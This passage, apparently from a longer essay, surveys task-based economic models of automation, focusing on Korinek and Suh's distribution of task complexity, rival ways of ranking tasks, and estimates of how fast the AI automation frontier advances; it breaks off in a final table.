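# Human work as a distribution of task complexity: what the tail implies for wages, growth and AI takeoff

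## The economic model behind the question: tasks, machines and capital

Task-based models in growth economics treat a country's output as the joint product of a very large number of separate tasks, each done by people or machines. Economists use them to work out how automation affects wages, profits and growth. Since 2023, a few economists have also ranked all the tasks in human work by how much computation a machine would need to perform them. In these models, machines can do the tasks below an automation frontier, which rises as computers improve, while the tasks above it still require people.

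Wage forecasts differ widely depending on the shape of that line-up. If some tasks are far harder than the rest, and there is no limit to how hard tasks can get, people may always have something to do that machines cannot, but if there is a hardest task, the frontier will eventually pass it.

### Why tasks and not one lump of labour

The textbook alternative has two inputs, labour and capital (machines, buildings, computers), and one formula that turns them into output. Technical progress usually enters as a multiplier, so the same workers and machines produce more. This describes a faster loom well enough, but not a loom that runs without a weaver. The formula treats labour as a single quantity, so a machine cannot take over part of it.

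A job can be treated as a bundle of tasks. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects the fare. If a self-driving car takes over the driving, the driver may lose the job despite still being able to do the other tasks. The models discussed here divide work further, into the smallest units, called atomistic tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading someone's expression.

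In these models, automating a task means that capital can produce it, where before only labour could. People can still do the work, but they now compete with machines for it, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The machine does not have to work the way a person does. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

### A two-task economy

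Suppose an economy has only two equally important tasks, A, done by machines, and B, done by people. The benefit of having more of A and no more of B depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The standard formula is Y = (½a^r + ½b^r)^(1/r), where Y is output, a and b are the amounts of the two tasks, and r = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and plenty of A largely makes up for a shortage of B. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like the engine and wheels of a car, and the scarce one limits output. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/a + 1/b), and no amount of A can raise output above twice the amount of B.

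In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The owner of a machine earns what one more machine would add, which economists call the return on capital. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers.

| Case | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one worker, any σ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ten machines, σ = 2 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |
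| Ten machines, σ = 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% |
| Ten machines, σ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| Ten machines that can do both tasks, any σ | 5.50 | 0.50 | 9% |

More machines raise the wage in all three middle rows. The wage rises most where output rises least, at σ = 0.5, because the worker is the bottleneck there and so receives a larger share of output. In that row, the return on a machine drops from 0.50 to less than 0.02.

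In the last row, machines can also do task B. The ten machines and the one worker are now interchangeable, so the economy has eleven identical units to spread over two tasks. Output is triple that of the row above, but the wage falls by 70 percent to its starting level, and the worker earns the same as a machine.

The example takes the ten machines as given, but machines have to be built. Each year people consume part of output and save the rest, and the savings pay for new machines. An economy that produces 100, saves 20 and loses 15 to wear and tear ends the year with 5 more units of capital. This process, called capital accumulation, speeds up when the return on capital is high, because saving then earns more, and slows when the return is low. Investment can't expand the human workforce in the same way, at least not quickly, which is why people have been the scarce input since the Industrial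 Revolution.

### From Zeira to weak links

Nakamura and Zeira trace the first task-based model to a 1961 paper by the economist David Champernowne. Later authors build on the version in Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). Zeira showed that firms adopt a labour-saving machine only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile, and that each round of automation gives the remaining workers more capital to work with, which raises wages and encourages the next round.

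The simplest form of the model sets σ at 1, which makes capital's share of income equal to the share of tasks that machines do. Long-run growth per person is then g/(1 − α), where g is the yearly improvement in technology and α is the automated share of tasks. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two-thirds. Under this model, growth and capital's share should both have risen through two centuries of automation, but for most of the twentieth century growth was fairly steady and labour's share stayed around two-thirds. A later paper by Zeira and Nakamura lists the vanishing labour share as a shortcoming of Zeira's 1998 model.

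Labour economists turned to tasks to explain why industries that bought computers also hired more college graduates. The usual explanation, that technology favours skill, mostly labelled the correlation without explaining it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed asking which tasks a computer can do. Their answer was routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can write out as explicit rules. They matched descriptions of what each occupation involves with American employment data from 1960 to 1998, and found that people did less routine work and more nonroutine work, most of all in the industries that computerized fastest. This shift accounted for about 60 percent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations, which a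 study of job titles alone would have missed.

Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a personal cheque. Machines now do both. Autor and colleagues had qualified their claim with "at present", but the two-way split between routine and nonroutine tasks described only what machines could do in 2003 and gave no way to predict which tasks they would take on next.

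Economists later found two ways to reconcile Zeira's model with the steady labour share. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) model an economy where machines take over old tasks while new ones are created in which people have the advantage. The balance partly corrects itself because automation makes labour cheaper to use, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for people. This correction fails if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, in which case machines end up doing every task.

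Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, kept the list of tasks fixed and set σ below 1. They call this a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest task limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Automation in this model concentrates a given workforce on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive, and spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer machines for each. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but people still receive about two-thirds of national income.

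A footnote in that chapter, crediting Restrepo, adds that if the yearly fraction is too large relative to investment, the result fails and all income goes to capital. Much of the later work builds on that footnote.

The value of σ is not settled, and the disagreement is about whether the list of tasks grows. Nakamura and Zeira need σ to be above 1 because new tasks keep arriving in their model, and firms would have no reason to take up a new task that only added another bottleneck. If the list is fixed, that reason no longer applies, and a value below 1 fits the steady labour share better.

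Economists now also use the weak-link version for measurement. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a task-based model to account for past American growth. In its preliminary estimates, the productivity of capital within tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On the paper's reading, the main gain from automation comes from moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

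### Korinek's two pictures

In all these models, the automated share of tasks rises either by assumption or through research effort. Aghion and colleagues admitted that they did not know how it should evolve. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, approached the problem by asking what the tasks that remain for people look like.

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek (2023) drew two possible distributions of the tasks a human brain can perform, arranged by complexity. The first has no upper limit, which matches experience since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over simple tasks and workers moved on to more complex ones. The second has a maximum, because Korinek reasoned that the brain is a physical device that processes information, so there must be some limit to the complexity of what it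 can do, which a machine could in principle reach.

The pictures lead to three scenarios. The endless curve gives business as usual. The curve with a limit gives two in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, arrives after twenty years or after five. The five-year scenario runs to the end of 2028, counted from the article's date. Korinek put the chance of each scenario at more than 10 percent and declined to choose between them. Wages rise at first in all three, then plummet in the two AGI scenarios as the economy nears full automation.

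The wage paths came from a formal model that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, released in 2024 as the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Korinek and Suh combine the tasks with an elasticity σ, much as in the two-task economy above. They rank the tasks by the computation a machine needs to perform them, and they assume that the frontier, I, grows exponentially at a steady rate g, as computer chips have long improved. The automated share, Φ, is the fraction of tasks that lie below I.

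Nakamura and Zeira had already ranked tasks, by how much capital a machine for each would cost. Korinek and Suh rank them by computation, whose past growth people can measure. Korinek noted in 2023 that the computation behind the most advanced AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade. The speed of the frontier and the shape of the distribution together determine the path of automation, so the model doesn't have to assume that path directly. The shape of the distribution is still a guess, but it is at least easier to see than a guess built into the path itself.

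Korinek and Suh also examine the last stretch before full automation. Earlier work had mostly treated full automation either as a limit that the economy approaches but never reaches or as a sudden change. They find that labour stops being scarce at some point before full automation, and the wage then drops to the return on capital, as in the last row of the table.

### Takeoff and growth explosions

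In AI forecasting, takeoff is the passage from AI that can do a substantial part of human work to AI that can do all of it, and its speed is the time this takes. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority, so the measure depends on what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it. Davidson says the 20 percent starting point is a judgement call: a few isolated successes such as driving might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent the world might already look very different. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses takeoff in another sense, the time from human-level AI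 to AI far beyond it.

A growth explosion is growth many times faster than the historical rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent, roughly ten times the usual pace in rich countries. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from disasters. An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

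Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, a mathematical singularity that presumably means the equations omit something. Both kinds usually result from the change that the last row of the table shows on a small scale. Once machines can do what workers do, savings can buy more of every input, and the shortage of people no longer limits output.

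These models are also cited outside academic economics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, includes an extreme case in which American output is 32 percent higher by 2030. The paper cites Korinek's scenarios and Davidson's takeoff model, among other work, for comparison.

Korinek and Suh's model can predict either rising or collapsing wages, depending on the pace and extent of automation. If automation proceeds slowly enough, they write, wages "may rise forever". If human tasks have an upper limit on complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Both cases use the same production function, the same σ and the same assumptions about how households save.

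## What makes one task more complex than another

A distribution of task complexity requires a unit of work and a scale for measuring how complex each unit is. Korinek and Suh use the atomistic task as the unit and the amount of computation a machine needs to perform it as the scale. Both choices have critics, and economists who use other scales make very different forecasts.

### Breaking a job into atomistic tasks

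Many studies of AI and work take their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into about 19,000 tasks. The top five for economists include studying data, supervising research projects and teaching the theories of economics. Korinek and Suh consider these entries far too broad. Teaching economics, they write, may involve overall planning, recalling theories, structuring them, preparing slides, speaking with the right expression, understanding students' questions and grading problem sets. The lecturer may also read the emotions on students' faces, judge their progress and adjust the plan.

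Korinek and Suh define an atomistic task as a well-defined computational assignment that contributes to a larger job task. The small scale matters because a broad task such as teaching has no single level of difficulty. Handing out problem sets takes a program almost no computation, while noticing that a student is lost probably takes a great deal.

Korinek and Suh also assume that the list of atomistic tasks never changes. They agree that new jobs appear at the level of O*NET, but argue that these jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what output to aim for, writes a prompt, types it in, reads the result, evaluates it, decides whether to try again and shares the outcome. People did all of these things long before chatbots existed. The model depends on this argument, because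 if new tasks kept appearing above the frontier, the automated share could stall even while machines improved.

### Running, training and human effort

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers. Korinek and Suh call a task complex if a machine needs many FLOP to perform it. Adding up figures in a spreadsheet takes very few, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot.

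The computation needed to do a task is different from the computation needed to train the machine beforehand, and from how hard people find the task. The human brain gives a sense of the sizes involved. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimated that the brain's 100 trillion or so connections do the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second. An hour of thought therefore takes roughly 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so Erdil put the computation behind a trained adult brain at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, some 280,000 times as much as the hour of thought. An AI developer can train a system once and then copy it, but each task the system does requires further computation.

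Korinek and Suh define a task's complexity by the computation needed to perform it. However, the chart they use to support a steadily rising frontier shows the computation used to train leading AI systems, and the two need not grow at the same pace. Their baseline equations also seem to fit training better. In those equations, a unit of capital does every task below the frontier equally well, so complexity determines when machines can take over a task but not what the task costs afterwards. This fits a one-off requirement such as training. If complexity measured the computation needed each time a task is performed, a task just below the frontier would cost more to automate than one far below it. In an extension, Korinek and Suh treat computation as a special kind of capital, which may earn very high returns until supply catches up.

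How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes in a brain or a computer. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer adds two numbers with a single FLOP, whereas a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Seeing feels effortless, but the brain devotes a large amount of tissue to it.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since seeing and moving are very old skills that natural selection has refined, while abstract reasoning is recent.

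Erdil refines the explanation by pointing out that the genome can specify the brain's design and the way it learns, but not what it knows. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes. Natural selection has had the time and pressure to produce very good designs for vision and movement, and machines have to make up for their worse designs with more computation or training data. Erdil adds that people differ little in skills that evolution has refined, which makes those skills look easy. He therefore expected machines to take over first where the best people far outperform the typical person. In December 2024 he put abstract reasoning in mathematics and software engineering among the early candidates, and expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later.

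For mathematics, that forecast has held up well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in the field. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved or helped to solve within a few months. He recalls that a few years earlier people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply reliably.

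Household robots are at a much earlier stage. In August 2026, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News) reported that start-ups were beginning to test humanoid robots in homes, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years. Two months later, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a company betting on a robot cleaning service for cluttered, unpredictable homes, where automation had worked poorly.

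The contrast fits Moravec's paradox, but it may not fit a ranking by computation. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as the blog Grey Enlightenment pointed out in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), and the proof may well have taken far more FLOP than folding a shirt would. The atomistic unit could resolve this. A proof is a very long string of small reasoning steps, each of which may take little computation even if the total is enormous, whereas catching a slipping plate may be a single step that takes a lot. On this reading, machines passed the complexity of a reasoning step some time ago, and proving the Riemann hypothesis took a huge number of such steps. That seems plausible to a point, though choosing which line of attack to pursue may itself be a hard step. This reading also means that nobody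 can infer a task's rank from the total computation it took.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) roughly estimates that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP for reasoning, while a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP per second to handle objects or find its way around. The upper figure for the robot is a hundred times Erdil's upper estimate for the entire brain, which controls a body and does much else. If both are right, today's robots use computation inefficiently, and better algorithms could make physical tasks rank much lower in complexity.

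*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay critical of the paradox, notes that computer vision was once a standard example of a task that is hard for machines. Around 2012, researchers ran deep learning, whose main ideas dated from the 1980s, on graphics chips, and performance jumped. Korinek and Suh treat better algorithms as another force pushing the frontier upwards. This works if an algorithm reduces the compute needed for every task by the same proportion. An algorithm that helps with seeing but does little for walking also changes how the tasks rank by complexity.

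The essay's main criticism is that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the tasks they discuss make the two kinds of difficulty look like opposites. This is a fair objection to Erdil's forecasting method. It does little to weaken Korinek and Suh's argument, which only requires human and machine difficulty to be different things.

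### Ranking tasks by whether anyone can check the result

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses another test to separate easy tasks from hard ones, which Shenk (2026) summarizes in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. An easy task, like transcribing a recording, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. A hard task, like diagnosing a cough, hiring the right candidate or teaching a class of teenagers, depends on context and gives no clear signal of success. Acemoglu argues that AI can only imitate average human behaviour in hard tasks, because it has no measure of success to improve against.

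Acemoglu's growth forecast is correspondingly small. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them, and estimates that total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) will rise by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Shenk reports that Acemoglu puts the affected share at about 5 percent of output, which would imply an average saving of about 13 percent. The paper adds that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy tasks.

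Shenk compares Acemoglu's figure of 0.71 percent with scenarios by Korinek in which output grows 18 percent a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. Acemoglu's figure covers a decade, so the annual gap is closer to 250-fold.

According to Shenk, Korinek replies that difficulty forms a continuum. Checking a medical diagnosis is harder than checking a transcript, which is harder than checking a sum, and AI systems will progress from one to the next as they scale up. Acemoglu classes teaching teenagers as hard, but much of it breaks down into atomistic tasks with clear success criteria, such as grading a test. It's an open question whether the remaining tasks are few and small or contain most of what makes a good teacher.

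Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives a historical reason to doubt that there is any fixed limit on what AI can do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne linked the spread of computers to programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, much as Autor and colleagues had linked it to explicit rules. Later advances in AI proved that prediction wrong. A newer extrapolation then failed in the same way, most notably because of generative AI.

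Still, the mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that ease of checking matters. A computer can check a Lean proof step by step, so an AI system can try repeatedly and get clear feedback each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Household chores don't fit this ranking. Robots still struggle with laundry, even though anyone can see at a glance whether a shirt is folded. Each attempt takes a physical robot and real time, so the feedback is slow to collect.

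### When checking is the expensive part

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) ranks tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost to a person of verifying the result, which together divide work into four zones. The cost of automation falls quickly as computation gets cheaper. The cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience.

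| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In this scheme, even an extremely complex task can lose its value to workers. Catalini and colleagues expect pay for complex but measurable work to fall towards the cost of the computation, however prestigious the job. People who can check the work and accept liability when something goes wrong remain scarce. Good checkers may become scarcer still, because junior staff no longer learn by doing routine work and senior staff turn their knowledge into training data. Firms may then deploy AI whose work nobody has checked.

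Korinek and Suh could answer that checking is a task too. Their list for the prompt engineer already includes reading and evaluating the output, so checking is in the ranking and the frontier may reach it. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can safely check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. Lean avoids this problem because a conventional program does the checking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two mathematical organizations expressed full confidence in a proof that people find almost unreadable. But checking with Lean works only if someone can state the goal in exact logical terms, and few jobs allow that.

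### Whether a single order exists

Each of these rankings might capture part of the truth. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used AI models to score O*NET's tasks on four factors: how much people vary in performance, how much training data exists, how much the task relies on tacit knowledge (skills that people can't put into words), and how far the brain's algorithms outperform artificial ones. Overall, management and scientific jobs were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. But tacit knowledge tended to move in the opposite direction from the other three factors, and it rose with wages. A task can look easy to automate on one factor and hard on another, so any single ranking depends on how much weight each factor gets.

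Earlier attempts to rank tasks don't agree with each other either. Schaal cites a correlation of only 0.31 between an index based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks. His own index has a correlation of 0.72 with a well-known one based on task ratings by people and GPT-4, but it isn't positively correlated with the indices that predate language models.

Korinek and Suh say that their results hold more broadly than for computation alone, and mathematically this is right. The model needs only an order in which machines take over tasks, and there will be one whatever the causes. But economists can't use an order they learn only afterwards to make forecasts. Computation was attractive because people can measure its past growth and extend the trend. Korinek and Suh also extend the model to treat cognitive and physical tasks separately, which handles the most obvious split but requires guessing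 a second distribution.

### Jobs as bundles

The next objection is that task models let firms hand each task to whoever does it most cheaply, whereas in real jobs one person usually has to do all of them. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, a lecture based on their joint research, assume that an occupation's tasks are indivisible, explicitly dropping the "atomistic task assignment" of the standard models. If machines take the expert part of a job, more people can do it, so employment rises and wages stagnate or fall. If machines take the simple part, the job becomes more specialized, so wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers more than doubled and their relative wages fell, while the number of proofreaders fell and their relative wages rose.

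Labour markets price jobs, not tasks, as Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) stress in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. In a weak bundle, AI can take over a task and leave the worker with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing anyone. Notes from a Princeton talk use radiology as the example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, partly because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

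*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how bundling can change the ranking itself, because AI can end up with a step that a person would do faster if AI also does the step next to it. The paper treats work as a sequence of steps and assumes that a person checks only the last step of any run of steps done by AI. Suppose a data scientist needs 50 minutes to do an analysis by hand, 200 minutes to write the report, and 60 minutes to check anything an AI produces. Taken alone, the analysis is faster by hand. But if the AI writes the report anyway, doing the analysis by hand brings the total to 110 minutes, while handing over both steps takes a single 60-minute check. Even if the AI gets the analysis wrong one time in ten and the scientist has to start the check again, the average is only 67 minutes.

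Demirer and colleagues then looked for this pattern in data on which work tasks people already give to AI. Steps done by AI are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. A language model had to guess the order of the steps for the occupations in O*NET, although it largely reproduced the order in processes that practitioners had documented. The pattern fits their theory, but it could also arise because neighbouring steps share features that the data don't record.

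If they are right, a task has no fixed place in the ranking, and the automated share may rise in jumps. It would change little until AI could do a longer chain of steps reliably enough, and then several steps would switch at once. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that direct evidence of such changes inside real projects is still limited.

Modellers have a partial answer. Demirer and colleagues find that, under additional assumptions, firms that work this way can still be described in aggregate by the same kind of formula Korinek and Suh use, with an elasticity of substitution. Coordination may also be a task like any other. Korinek and Suh's lecturer has to keep track of the plan while doing everything else, and once machines can do that too, even a strong bundle gives no protection. This answer is strongest close to full automation, which is Korinek and Suh's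 main interest.

Every worker in Korinek and Suh's baseline model can do every task, so the model can't show one occupation gaining while another loses. Autor (2026), in his MIT lecture *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the difference between tasks and jobs "has no bite" in atomistic models like this one, with a single type of labour. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, let workers differ in their skills at each task. When AI automates one task in a job, the others matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on how good that worker is at the remaining tasks. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

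### Whether new tasks are really new

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the creation of new tasks keeps people employed, and Autor and Thompson call new tasks the opposite of automation. The prompt-engineering argument is meant to rule out this way of keeping people employed, but it only partly succeeds. New jobs may well require no mental function that people lacked before, since the human brain has hardly changed. But the distribution also depends on how much of each atomistic task the economy uses, and new jobs can change those amounts.

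Suppose machines can do 60 percent of all atomistic tasks. A new kind of job then grows to a tenth of all work. It consists entirely of existing atomistic tasks, but machines can do only 30 percent of them. The automated share falls to 57 percent, although the automation frontier has not moved and nobody has invented a new atomistic task. The share would rise instead if machines could do more of the new work than of the old. Korinek and Suh rule out both cases by assuming that the mix of atomistic tasks stays fixed. That assumption is separate from the claim that the list of atomistic tasks stays fixed, and the prompt engineer example doesn't support the assumption of a fixed mix.

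## The distribution of tasks and the moving automation frontier

Korinek and Suh hold the list and mix of atomistic tasks fixed, so a single curve can describe all human work. The curve, Φ(i), gives the share of tasks with complexity i or less, and it rises from 0 towards 1 as i grows. When the automation frontier is at I, the automated share of tasks is Φ(I), and people do the remaining 1 − Φ(I). For example, if 600 of an economy's 1,000 atomistic tasks take a billion FLOP or less, a frontier at a billion FLOP automates 60 percent of tasks and leaves 400 to people.

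The frontier follows the formula I = I₀e^(gt), where I₀ is its position today, t is the number of years from now and g is its growth rate. Growth compounds continuously, so g is lower than the yearly percentage increase. Under Moore's law, which holds that chip performance doubles about every two years, g is about 0.35 and the frontier rises by 41 percent a year. The logarithm of I rises in a straight line, so the frontier takes the same time to go from 10 to 100 as from 1,000 to 10,000. The formulas below therefore all use log i, the natural logarithm of complexity.

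### Three shapes for the curve

Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution for their business-as-usual scenario, Φ(i) = 1 − e^(−λ log i) = 1 − i^(−λ), on a scale where the simplest task has a complexity of 1. When the automation frontier is at complexity I, the share of tasks not yet automated is I^(−λ), so each 1 percent rise in the frontier removes about λ percent of the remaining tasks. Because the frontier grows at a constant rate g, the remaining share falls at the constant rate λg and never reaches zero. Aghion and colleagues assumed this path directly. Korinek and Suh derive it from the Pareto tail and the frontier's steady growth, which a critic can dispute separately.

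The AGI scenarios use a bounded distribution, Φ(i) = 1 − (1 − log i / log Imax)^β, where Imax is the complexity of the hardest task. Korinek and Suh set β to 1, which gives log i / log Imax. Each tenfold rise in the frontier then automates an equal share of all work until none is left. If the hardest task were 10^10 times as complex as the simplest, each share would be 10 percent. A higher β would put more of the work near the easy end. Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effect on the economy, use related bounded distributions.

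The last scenario, a sudden bout of automation followed by a slow tail, mixes the two curves. A share ω of the work, between 0 and 1, follows the bounded curve, and the rest follows the Pareto curve. The table shows how much work each shape leaves to people as the frontier rises. Its mixture gives the two curves equal weight and uses the thicker Pareto tail.

| Frontier, relative to the simplest task | Pareto, λ = 0.03 | Pareto, λ = 0.3 | Bounded, hardest task at 10^10 | Half bounded, half Pareto |
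|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 93% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 13% | 70% | 76% |
| 10^5 | 71% | 3% | 50% | 60% |
| 10^10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 25% |
| 10^20 | 25% | 0.0001% | 0% | 13% |

An endless tail of tasks can still leave people little work. With λ at 0.3, the Pareto curve leaves them far less than the bounded curve does for most of the automation frontier's advance, even though only the bounded curve eventually leaves them none.

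Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 60.8 percent of tasks, a figure they chose so that labour initially earns 66 percent of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, the remaining 39.2 percent shrinks by 1 percent a year and is still about 32 percent of all tasks after twenty years. In the baseline AGI scenario, it shrinks by a constant amount each year and reaches zero after twenty years, so machines take over a growing fraction of the remaining tasks: a twentieth in the first year, a tenth in the eleventh and half in the nineteenth.

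Korinek and Suh took the lengths of their two AGI scenarios, twenty years and five, from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive. They then defined the hardest task as whatever the frontier will have reached by the end of each scenario, so the dates are assumptions, not based on measurements of computing power. Under Moore's law, the twenty-year scenario implies that the hardest task is about a thousand times as complex as those at today's frontier. If the frontier instead grows twelvefold a year, the same scenario implies a hardest task about 4 × 10^21 times as complex. If the gap is only a thousandfold, a frontier growing that fast would close it in under three years.

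Korinek and Suh suggest that the mixture's long tail might consist of tasks that stay with people for legal or cultural reasons. But a law that reserves sentencing for human judges doesn't depend on how much computation sentencing takes, and faster chips wouldn't reduce the work it protects by 1 percent a year. A fixed block of work that is never automated would represent such a law better than a Pareto tail does.

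### Why λ means little without g

The tail parameter λ depends on the scale used to measure complexity. Suppose one economist measures a task's complexity by the FLOP it needs and another by the square of that number. Both rank the tasks in the same order, but on the second scale the frontier grows twice as fast and λ is half as large. The product λg is therefore the same on both scales, and so is the path of the remaining share.

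Korinek and Suh's long-run results for wages and labour's share of income depend on the tail and the frontier only through λg, the rate of automation. For wages to rise forever, one version of their abstract requires "a sufficiently thick infinite tail", while the National Bureau of Economic Research version requires that automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly". With a Pareto distribution these are the same condition, because how thick the tail must be depends on how fast the frontier moves.

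For business as usual, Korinek and Suh set λg directly at 0.01, which gives output growth of about 2 percent a year, similar to that of rich countries over the past century. If the frontier follows Moore's law, g is 0.35, and a λg of 0.01 requires a λ of about 0.029. If the frontier instead follows the computation used to train leading AI systems, which had been doubling every six months, g is about 1.4, and the remaining share would fall by about 4 percent a year with the same λ. To keep the fall at 1 percent a year, λ would have to be about 0.007.

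### How fast the frontier is moving

Newer estimates of g are higher still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Better algorithms and data also raise the frontier, because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Researchers combine both effects in a measure called effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much computation and each FLOP achieves three times as much, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

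The efficiency gain is much harder to measure than the computation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The tenfold figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a capable assistant or reasoner.

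If training compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, and efficiency improves at the older threefold rate, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Under the central estimates of fivefold for compute and tenfold for efficiency, it grows fiftyfold.

A measure based on running costs may be closer to Korinek and Suh's definition of complexity. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Better algorithms account for about threefold a year, and competition and cheaper hardware also contribute. If the same fall in price applies to the hardest tasks that machines can do, the frontier for a fixed budget rises five- to tenfold a year.

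| Measure of the frontier's growth | Growth per year | g | λ needed for a 1% rate of automation | Rate of automation if λ = 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.4× | 0.35 | 0.029 | 1% |
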